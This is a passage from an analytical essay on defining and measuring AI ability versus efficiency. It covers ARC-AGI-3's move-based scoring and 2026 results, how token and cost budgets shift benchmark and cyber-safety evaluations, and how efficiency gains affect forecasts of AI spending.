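We can reach a similar verdict without dividing anything. Evolution learns by trying out organisms, and most of its failures happen in the environment. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent loses reward while making such mistakes. Evolution would therefore score poorly in any environment that gives most of its reward early, even though the formula ignores computation. The example supports counting experience, which the formula already does, more than it supports counting computation.

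A deadline would also distinguish human engineers from evolution. If both had ten years to produce a new flying machine, the engineers would win easily. Yudkowsky expects they would also win if they had as long as evolution has had, but nobody can check this.

It is also hard to say whether evolution is slow for the problem it faces. Aaronson recounts that the logician Kurt Gödel doubted whether natural selection could have produced the human body in the time available, but he sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has tried to make such questions precise by asking which adaptations can evolve in a polynomial number of generations, and which behaviours a system could learn efficiently but not evolve. According to Aaronson, this theory is nowhere near letting us calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time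 for a human brain to evolve. Evolution is slower than an engineer at some tasks, but we don't know how close it comes to the best any process of its kind could do.

### Reporting two quantities

If ability and efficiency are different, we could report both. The rat would have the same ability as a human but use a much smaller brain. The two theorem provers would have equal ability, but one would use a thousand times as many computers. Block's table would have great ability but need an impossible amount of memory. We could describe all these cases without agreeing on which system is the most intelligent.

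*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) considers energy use separately from ability. It simplifies universal intelligence to a weighted sum of a system's results on a finite set of tasks, so the same results give the same ability score whether the system uses 20 watts or 20,000.

Reporting ability and resources separately also avoids many of the problems with ratios. It helps us compare people with machines too, because the names of resources can be misleading. Chen gives the example of memory. We can fill a computer's memory or install more of it, but neither phrase makes sense for a person. A definition based on making the best use of memory would therefore mean different things for people and machines. If we report memory separately, this ambiguity doesn't affect the ability score.

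The best objection is that a system has no single level of ability until we set a budget. In the invented example with systems A and B, A solved 30 tasks with $60 and 90 tasks with $900. Neither number measures A's ability independently of its resources. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* recognises part of this problem by scoring an algorithm and its hardware together, so changing the hardware can change the score even if the program stays the same.

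Defining ability as what a system could do with unlimited resources would remove most of the differences we care about. The exhaustive chess program, for example, would rank above every chess program that people use.

Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by measuring a policy, which has a definite score even without a resource limit. But a real system's policy depends on its hardware and how much time it has to think, so we have to state both when we score its ability. The measurement therefore has to include a resource limit even if the definition doesn't, though we don't have to give a system extra credit for using less than the limit.

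## A benchmark scored by efficiency: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark from ARC Prize, applies an efficiency definition to real systems. It is a collection of small video games without instructions, and a system gets a high score only if it finishes them in about as few moves as a person would. ARC Prize designed it to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and by November a model had scored 100 percent.

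### The games and the human testers

Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. After each action, the player sees what has changed. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

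ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Individual testers often failed. In one public game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six people finished all seven levels and one finished none.

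Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 private for testing commercial models and 55 more for its annual competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that developers can't prepare for them by practising on the public games.

### From moves to a score

The score for a level depends on how many moves the system took compared with a human:

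level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Without squaring, the system that took 20 moves would score 50 percent, which ARC Prize considered too generous. The human figure is the median among the testers who completed the level. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle results.

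In practice, ARC Prize stops a commercial model once it has used five times the human number of moves, because long runs are expensive. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4 percent, and the system that needs 100 moves scores zero.

A system that beats the human figure can score slightly more than 100 percent on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the limit as 115 percent in its text, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives about 132 percent. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the limit at 115 percent.

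Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human moves | System's moves | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | 5.95 |

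The system scores 5.95 / 15, or about 40 percent. It solved level 3 in half the human move count, which would have scored 400 percent without the limit.

The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 for a system that completes four of five levels. A system that completes them all can use extra credit from one level to make up for another. If it earned 115 percent on the first four levels, it could take about 20 percent more moves than the human on the fifth and still score 100 percent for the game. With a limit of 132 percent, it could take 68 percent more.

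### What the score doesn't count

Only actions submitted to the game count as moves, so reasoning steps, calls to software tools and retries inside the model don't count. The game also waits between moves, as the environment does in Legg and Hutter's formula, so slow thinking doesn't lower the score. Once a system has worked out the rules, it could write its own copy of the game, try a million plans there and submit only the best one. If the two theorem provers made the same moves in these games, they would get the same score, even though one used a thousand times as many computers.

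The score therefore measures economy of action, while money appears only on the other axis of ARC Prize's leaderboard chart.

### Results from March to December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led at the benchmark's release with 0.5 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.2 and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.1. ARC Prize later reviewed the records of two newer models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the most common failure, a model correctly saw what a key did, for example that it rotated an object, but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

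In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

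OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own memory-management features, including ones that preserve the model's reasoning. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the adapter, for about $19,000. At the maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves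 than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves.

Several models have since reached or come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Their scores still differ on the standard harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results the foundation announced on December 4.

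| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Progress on earlier ARC puzzles doesn't guarantee progress on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't require exploration, but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

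### A score for a model and its harness

With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2, but with the standard harness it loses by 11 points, so we can't say which is better at these games without naming the harness. The same problem arose with bounded optimality, where a system's grade depended on whether we counted the model as part of the machine or part of the program.

ARC Prize originally argued for a minimal harness because people can build knowledge of the games into a more elaborate one, and the score would then partly measure those people's intelligence. In an early experiment, researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The 97.1 percent score also counts against the idea that models fail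 because they receive the grid as text while people see a picture, since the model played very well from the same text.

This is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for the games, but it is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about the games and are also used in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would probably play badly too, and we wouldn't treat the result as a fair measure of how well they learn. But the adapter varies between companies, so a difference in scores may come partly from how well each company manages memory. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" in comments to The Decoder, but considered it acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

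Some comparisons have mixed results from different test conditions. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage did this, and notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent under comparable conditions, which is still a very large improvement in under two months. The Decoder similarly put GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Sol's result was for the easier public games. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on those games and 7.8 percent on the private ones.

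OpenAI described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Its definition of AGI requires a system to be able to learn any skill a human can, and matching people at one kind of puzzle game is only part of that. ARC Prize plans to release a successor in early 2027 that tests whether systems can come up with new ideas.

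### More thinking at a lower cost

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. We might expect more thinking to cost more, but it often cost less:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
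| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Every move requires another call to the model. At higher effort settings, Astra finished games in fewer moves, and the savings on calls outweighed the cost of the extra thinking. With the standard harness, maximum effort scored higher than medium effort at about half the cost.

TNW reports that, on games that Astra solved with either harness, runs with the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness. In these runs, retaining earlier work apparently helped more than doing more reasoning on each turn.

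Ability and efficiency can therefore rise together, but don't always. Low effort cost less than medium effort with the standard harness, although it also involved less thinking. OpenAI's o3 needed much more computation to get the higher of its two scores on the first ARC puzzles. Those puzzles have no sequence of moves to shorten, so the extra thinking could save less.

Astra used few actions, but it was still expensive by human standards. Its 99.9 percent run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester typically tried nine games in a session, and the fee and bonus together came to roughly $20 for each game the tester finished. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices. The price of using a model covers much more than electricity, so testers' pay is the fairer comparison, and by that measure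 Astra cost about 17 times as much.

The ARC Prize competition instead gives every entry a fixed limit on resources. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. It used a freely available model, compressed to fit the hardware. As it played, it kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code so that it didn't have to rediscover them. We can't directly compare its score with those of commercial models, because the games were different and entrants could design their systems specifically for them. But the result shows that a system can play fairly well on a small machine.

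### Can one number represent efficiency?

*ARC-AGI-3* notes that a player might use many resources, including data, time, computation and risk, and calls its choice to count only moves an "opinionated decision". The main advantage of this choice is that we can count moves the same way for people and machines. We have no similar unit for comparing computation in a brain with computation in a data centre.

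Moves are also how a player gets information in these games. Someone who finishes in few moves must have learned the rules from little experience, which is close to how Chollet defined intelligence in 2019. Counting moves also penalises trial and error. The top two entries in a 2025 preview competition both tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination. This can eventually solve a level, but few people would consider it as intelligent as working out the rules.

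These reasons support counting moves, but they give weaker support for treating the count as a measure of every resource. The score penalises trying many moves in the game, but not searching through many options inside the model before each move. It also reflects risk only roughly. A cautious player might use several extra moves to test a dangerous-looking object from a distance, and would score lower than a reckless player who happened to survive.

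The score also depends on which human the system is compared with. ARC Prize originally used the second-best tester on each level, then switched to the median. If the second-best person took 10 moves and the median person took 15, a system that took 20 would have scored 25 percent under the old rule and would score 56 percent now. From the game records, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games, partly because many people don't finish and partly because squaring sharply lowers slower players' scores. A score of 48 percent could therefore be typical of a human, although it looks like less than half of human ability. ARC Prize also paid its testers to finish games but not to save moves, so some might have done better with a different incentive.

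Combining completion and efficiency in one score also hides what a system can do. In a game with five levels, a system scores 40 percent if it matches the human number of moves on the first three and never finishes the other two. Another system also scores 40 percent if it finishes all five but takes about 58 percent more moves than the human on each. A company that needs the whole job done would much prefer the second system, while one with only simple jobs might prefer the first. Reporting the levels completed alongside the number of moves would distinguish the two, as would ARC Prize's per-level results.

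## How cost and compute budgets change capability evaluations

ARC-AGI-3 includes efficiency in its score. Most other capability evaluations report how many tasks a system completed, but the result can still depend on when the evaluator stops each attempt. Many software benchmarks stop a model once it has spent about $1 to $10 on a task, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, allows far more spending. Models have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and one attempt at one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

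Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished a MirrorCode task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. If the model spent the money at a steady rate, a $10 limit would have stopped it after about half an hour, and the evaluation would have recorded a failure.

### Three questions about the same system

An evaluator can measure the most a system can do at any affordable cost, what it does on a fixed budget, or what it does per unit of resource. In the earlier example, system A did better on a budget of $900, and system B did better on $60. B's results per dollar also depended on the budget, falling from about 4.2 tasks per dollar at $6 to 1 task per dollar at $60.

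Measuring maximum capability applies a goal-achievement definition of intelligence to a real system, with the budget set as high as anyone would plausibly go. This suits a safety evaluator, who needs to know whether someone could use a model to do serious harm. Measuring capability at a fixed budget is closer to a bounded definition because it takes the limits as given, although it doesn't measure how close the system came to the best possible result. This suits a researcher who has changed a training method and wants to hold everything else constant. Measuring results per unit of resource corresponds to an efficiency definition and suits a buyer with limited money and many tasks.

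METR (2026) describes these measures using a function s(x), the score a system reaches when it spends x. A fixed-budget score is s(x) at one chosen x. To find the maximum score, evaluators usually raise x until the score nearly stops rising, which doesn't work if the curve never levels off. They can also find the lowest x that reaches a target score, but no such x exists if the system can't reach the target. Another option is to put a value on the score and subtract the spending, as in resource rationality.

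For many buyers, the value of the solved tasks minus their cost is a more useful measure than tasks solved per dollar. Suppose a firm can choose among budgets of $6, $60, $300 and $900. If each solved task is worth $20, its best choice is B at $60, which solves 60 tasks for a net gain of $1,140. If each is worth $50, its best choice is A at $900, which solves 90 tasks for a net gain of $3,600. Each option's number of tasks per dollar stays the same when the value of a task changes, so the firm can't use that ratio alone to decide which system to buy.

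### Accuracy per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divided a model's accuracy by the average power its processor draws. To find out whether small models on personal computers could take over some of the work of data centres, they tested more than 20 of them on about a million questions, including real ChatGPT prompts and graduate-level exam questions. For the chat prompts, a reply counted as correct if another model judged it at least as good as a large model's reply.

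The best small model of 2023, on the best local hardware of that year, answered 23.2 percent of the questions correctly. The best combination of 2025 answered 71.3 percent correctly, with 5.3 times the accuracy per watt. These figures imply that power draw fell from about 293 watts to 171.

Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long a computer takes to answer, because watts measure the rate of energy use. Two equally accurate computers that each draw 100 watts get the same score, even if one runs for ten minutes and uses ten times as much energy as the other, which runs for one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which accounts for total energy and rose 18-fold.

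The choice between watts and joules also changes how much of the progress is attributed to hardware. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 on either measure. Better hardware improved accuracy per watt by a factor of 1.7 and accuracy per joule by a factor of 5.9, because newer chips also answer faster. Accuracy per watt matters for a laptop that might overheat, while accuracy per joule matters to someone paying the electricity bill.

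### Value per dollar, hour and joule

Accuracy weights every question equally, whereas *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a model's work is worth. The study used 220 professional tasks, such as preparing accounts for a music tour, from 44 occupations. An expert had already done each task without AI. If a judge rated the model's work at least as good as the expert's, the study valued the model's work at the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. Otherwise, it valued the work at zero. The study then subtracted the cost of running the model and divided this net value by each resource in turn.

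| Model | Net value per task | Per dollar of running cost | Per hour of running time | Per megajoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $72 | $37.69 | $191 | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $64 | $15.46 | $75 | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41 | $47.38 | $317 | $418 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $38 | $19.09 | $102 | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35 | $31.03 | $136 | $336 |

GPT-OSS 120B performs better than GLM 5.2 per megajoule but worse per dollar and per hour. The two models took about the same time and cost about the same to run, at just under $2 a task, but GPT-OSS 120B used 68 percent less energy. The running cost is mainly hardware rental, which depends on how long a model occupies a processor, so it hardly reflects how much power the processor draws. Part of the difference between the models may come from the processors, because GLM 5.2 was too large for the eight that ran the other models and ran on eight of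 a newer type.

Gemma 4 31B leads on all three ratios, but these are the right guide to choosing a model only if energy runs out before tasks do. A firm with 100 tasks would gain about $7,200 from GLM 5.2 and $4,100 from Gemma, after paying for the model. With 1,000 megajoules of energy and unlimited tasks, Gemma would complete about 10,300 tasks worth $418,000, while GLM 5.2 would complete about 2,300 worth $168,000.

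The dollar values are rough because the judge was a small AI model, which agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. The values also depend on who the model competes with. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI, its net value per megajoule fell by 70 percent, although its work and energy use hadn't changed.

### How scores rise with token budgets

Outside evaluators can't measure how much energy most commercial models use, but they can count tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has published much of the evidence on how token limits affect scores. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual for hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from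 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains require more and more tokens. For example, if a doubling adds 5 points, a model with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt needs 10 million more to gain 5 points, while a model with a budget of 40 million needs 40 million more.

A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered tasks beyond hacking. It ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The models could summarise their earlier work when the context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, they were told whether each answer was correct.

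| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

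The small gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, raising the token limit 625-fold made almost no difference, so extra tokens apparently don't help with those questions, at least with this set-up. The limit for TerminalBench rose by only 37 percent, and it was already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower limit and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

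A model's score also depends on how its token budget is divided between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single attempt with 5 million tokens solved 42 percent of the questions on average. Splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts of 500,000 tokens solved 61 percent at least once. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added only about 3 points on average, and three of the newer models did worse. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is realistic when the answer is a program that either runs or crashes, but less so for a difficult history question, where the right answer is harder to recognise.

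### Longer tasks and steeper trends

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a given chance of completing. Using an 80 percent chance of success, AISI estimated the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks at about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

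A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models could solve a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed, but solved tasks with fewer tokens on only four. Measuring efficiency alone would therefore have missed some of the progress.

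AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track trends. Without it, models succeed so often on the existing tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. This is a good reason for a fixed budget, provided nobody reads the result as the most a model can do.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if the cost of the longest tasks grows faster than the time horizon, part of the apparent progress comes from evaluators spending more. Readers could check for this if evaluators reported the cost of each result.

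Raising the token limit doesn't always improve performance much. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance eventually levels off for models from every period it examined. It also estimates that a developer who cuts training computation to a tenth needs about 25 times as much computation when running the model to make up for it.

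### Comparing people and models on the same budget

A time horizon compares a model with people who had as long as they needed. In a separate study, METR (2026) gives people and models the same amount of money. It defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget above which people achieve more than the model. Models tend to outperform people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, because they stop producing useful ideas sooner.

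METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1 percent faster. It then had several models try to improve on the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The best models cut the time by about 1.2 percent, the improvement expected from a person with a $3,000 budget.

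In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money went on processors for testing ideas, and only a small part went on the models' tokens. Counting only tokens would have made the models look several times cheaper than they were. METR also reran the final programs and found that the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was entirely noise.

### Why safety tests look for the maximum

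Suppose a model can carry out a damaging cyberattack in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt costs $5,000. An attacker would spend about $50,000 for each success. Many criminal groups and every government could afford that, even though the model would rank far below one that writes convincing scam emails for a cent each when measured by successes per dollar. A safety evaluator therefore tries to find out what the model could do for someone determined to succeed.

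The budgets needed can be small. In AISI's tests with 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A serious attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens to save a few dollars. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could cross a safety threshold.

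Money is only part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. METR first tries different harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each real task, looks for cheating, and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

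Outside evaluators also depend on the developer, who may know better ways to use the model. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not independently verify, that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also tested OpenAI's Codex harness, which performed worse than METR's. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up the harness and access to the model's unedited reasoning.

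No test can establish that a model could never do better. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's capability, and a different harness might raise a score that has levelled off. Even on the MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Evaluators have to set the budget by judging the most that a plausible attacker would spend.

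### The price of a dangerous capability

A maximum score reported without its cost doesn't show how many people could achieve it. If two models can both carry out the same attack, one for $100,000 and the other for $100, far more people could afford the attack with the cheaper model. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring capability at both high and low budgets, to show what a well-funded group could do and what almost anyone could do.

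OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into capability levels. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, at the High level for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks. Giving all three the same level is sensible if the aim is to decide which models need strong safeguards, but it doesn't show whether misuse would cost the same with each model.

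Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is similar to Erol and colleagues' cost per correct answer. When the spending limit is very low, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the limit rises, then increases again once most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks. The lowest cost per success is a reasonable estimate of what a careful attacker would pay.

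Money can also replace skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical expertise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the price of a given result as falling rapidly over time. A small gang may be able to afford an attack a few years after only a government could, so a safety report should give the date as well as the price.

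Larger budgets may help models less with cyber defence than with attack. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models solved more tasks on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, when given larger budgets. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost. These results come from only one benchmark of each kind, so they are weak evidence about attack and defence in general.

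### Speed as one of the abilities

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) include speed among the abilities a system must have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. It groups the abilities listed in a leading psychological theory of human intelligence into ten areas, such as mathematics, memory and speed, each worth 10 percent of the total score. A system that did everything as well as an adult, but far too slowly, would score about 90 percent.

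This adds time to the definition, but not efficiency. The two theorem provers both finish in an afternoon, so they would get equal marks for speed, even though one needs a thousand computers. A developer can also increase speed by using more energy. When Zeinali and colleagues ran the same model on eight processors instead of one, it finished 22 percent sooner and used more than three times as much energy, with almost no change in the value of its work. Its mark for speed might rise, but its value per joule would fall by about two thirds.

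Scoring speed separately lets a system make up for slowness with high scores on other measures. This is reasonable for writing a report but not for driving a car. Bounded optimality handles this difference better, because slowness lowers the score only in tasks where time matters.

*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (Doleh and Chinnam, 2026) proposes nine dimensions for describing how a system thinks, including processing efficiency. This dimension combines response time and token use with answer quality, so it is closer to an efficiency definition than a score for speed alone. The framework is meant to diagnose a system's strengths and weaknesses, not to decide whether it is an AGI, and so far it is only a theoretical proposal.

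### What a full report would contain

Researchers have asked for better cost reporting for years, including Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in 2018. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues warned that maximising accuracy alone can lead to unlimited costs. Their example, which METR quotes, is AlphaCode, a program that writes code. It solved almost no problems on the first try, more than 15 percent with 1,000 tries, and more than 30 percent with a million.

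A full report would give a budget-performance curve, from the smallest budget anyone would use to the largest that is plausible. Here is an invented example for a model that makes five attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks:

| Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 of 500 | $0.20 | $10 | 4 minutes |
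| 10 million | 150 of 500 | $1.80 | $6 | 30 minutes |
| 50 million | 200 of 500 | $8.00 | $20 | 2 hours |

The report would list each resource separately, date its dollar costs, and state which hardware its energy figures cover. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured only the main processor's energy use, while Zeinali and colleagues also included memory and the supporting processor, so their results aren't directly comparable. The report would also include the cost of experiments, paid software and human help, as well as the cost of training if the developer discloses it.

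Readers would also need to know how the model could use its budget, including the harness, how many answers it could submit and whether anyone told it which were right. METR adds that people and models should know their budget in advance, since someone with a week will plan differently from someone with a day. A score from the first day of a week-long attempt may therefore be lower than the score from an attempt planned for one day.

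A table with this information can serve different readers. A firm that wants to find flaws in its own software at the lowest price per flaw would choose the 10-million-token limit. A researcher could compare any row with the same row for another model. A safety evaluator would see from the bottom row that the success rate was still rising, and test the model again with a larger budget.

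## Forecasting how much compute, energy and money AI will use

The amount of compute, energy and money AI will use depends partly on efficiency, which determines how much a system uses for a given result. It also depends on how many results people want and what they would gain by spending more. So even if intelligence means getting more from fewer resources, smarter AI systems may not use less in total.

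### Fixed targets and open-ended work

Suppose a firm's output is A√R, where R is its spending on computing in dollars and A is the productivity of its AI system. Because of the square root, the firm has to spend four times as much to double its output.

Suppose a firm that spends R dollars on an AI system gets A√R units of output. A firm with 100 recordings to transcribe and no other use for the system spends $100 when A is 10, since 10 × √100 = 100. If A doubles to 20, it spends $25. Another firm can sell everything it produces at $2 a unit. Its profit is 2A√R − R, which is highest when R = A², so it spends $100 when A is 10 and $400 when A is 20.

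| | Spending when A = 10 | Spending when A = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target of 100 units | $100 | $25 |
| Unlimited sales at $2 a unit | $100 | $400 |

The same improvement cuts the first firm's spending to a quarter and quadruples the second's. To predict whether a firm's spending will fall or rise, we need to know what the firm wants and what extra spending would bring, and no definition of intelligence contains that information.

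A better system can also reduce spending on open-ended work if its returns diminish sooner. In the earlier example, a firm that earns $20 per solved task and can only use system A maximizes its profit by spending $300. Once it can use system B, it maximizes its profit by spending only $60, because B solves few additional tasks beyond that amount.

### Rebound effects

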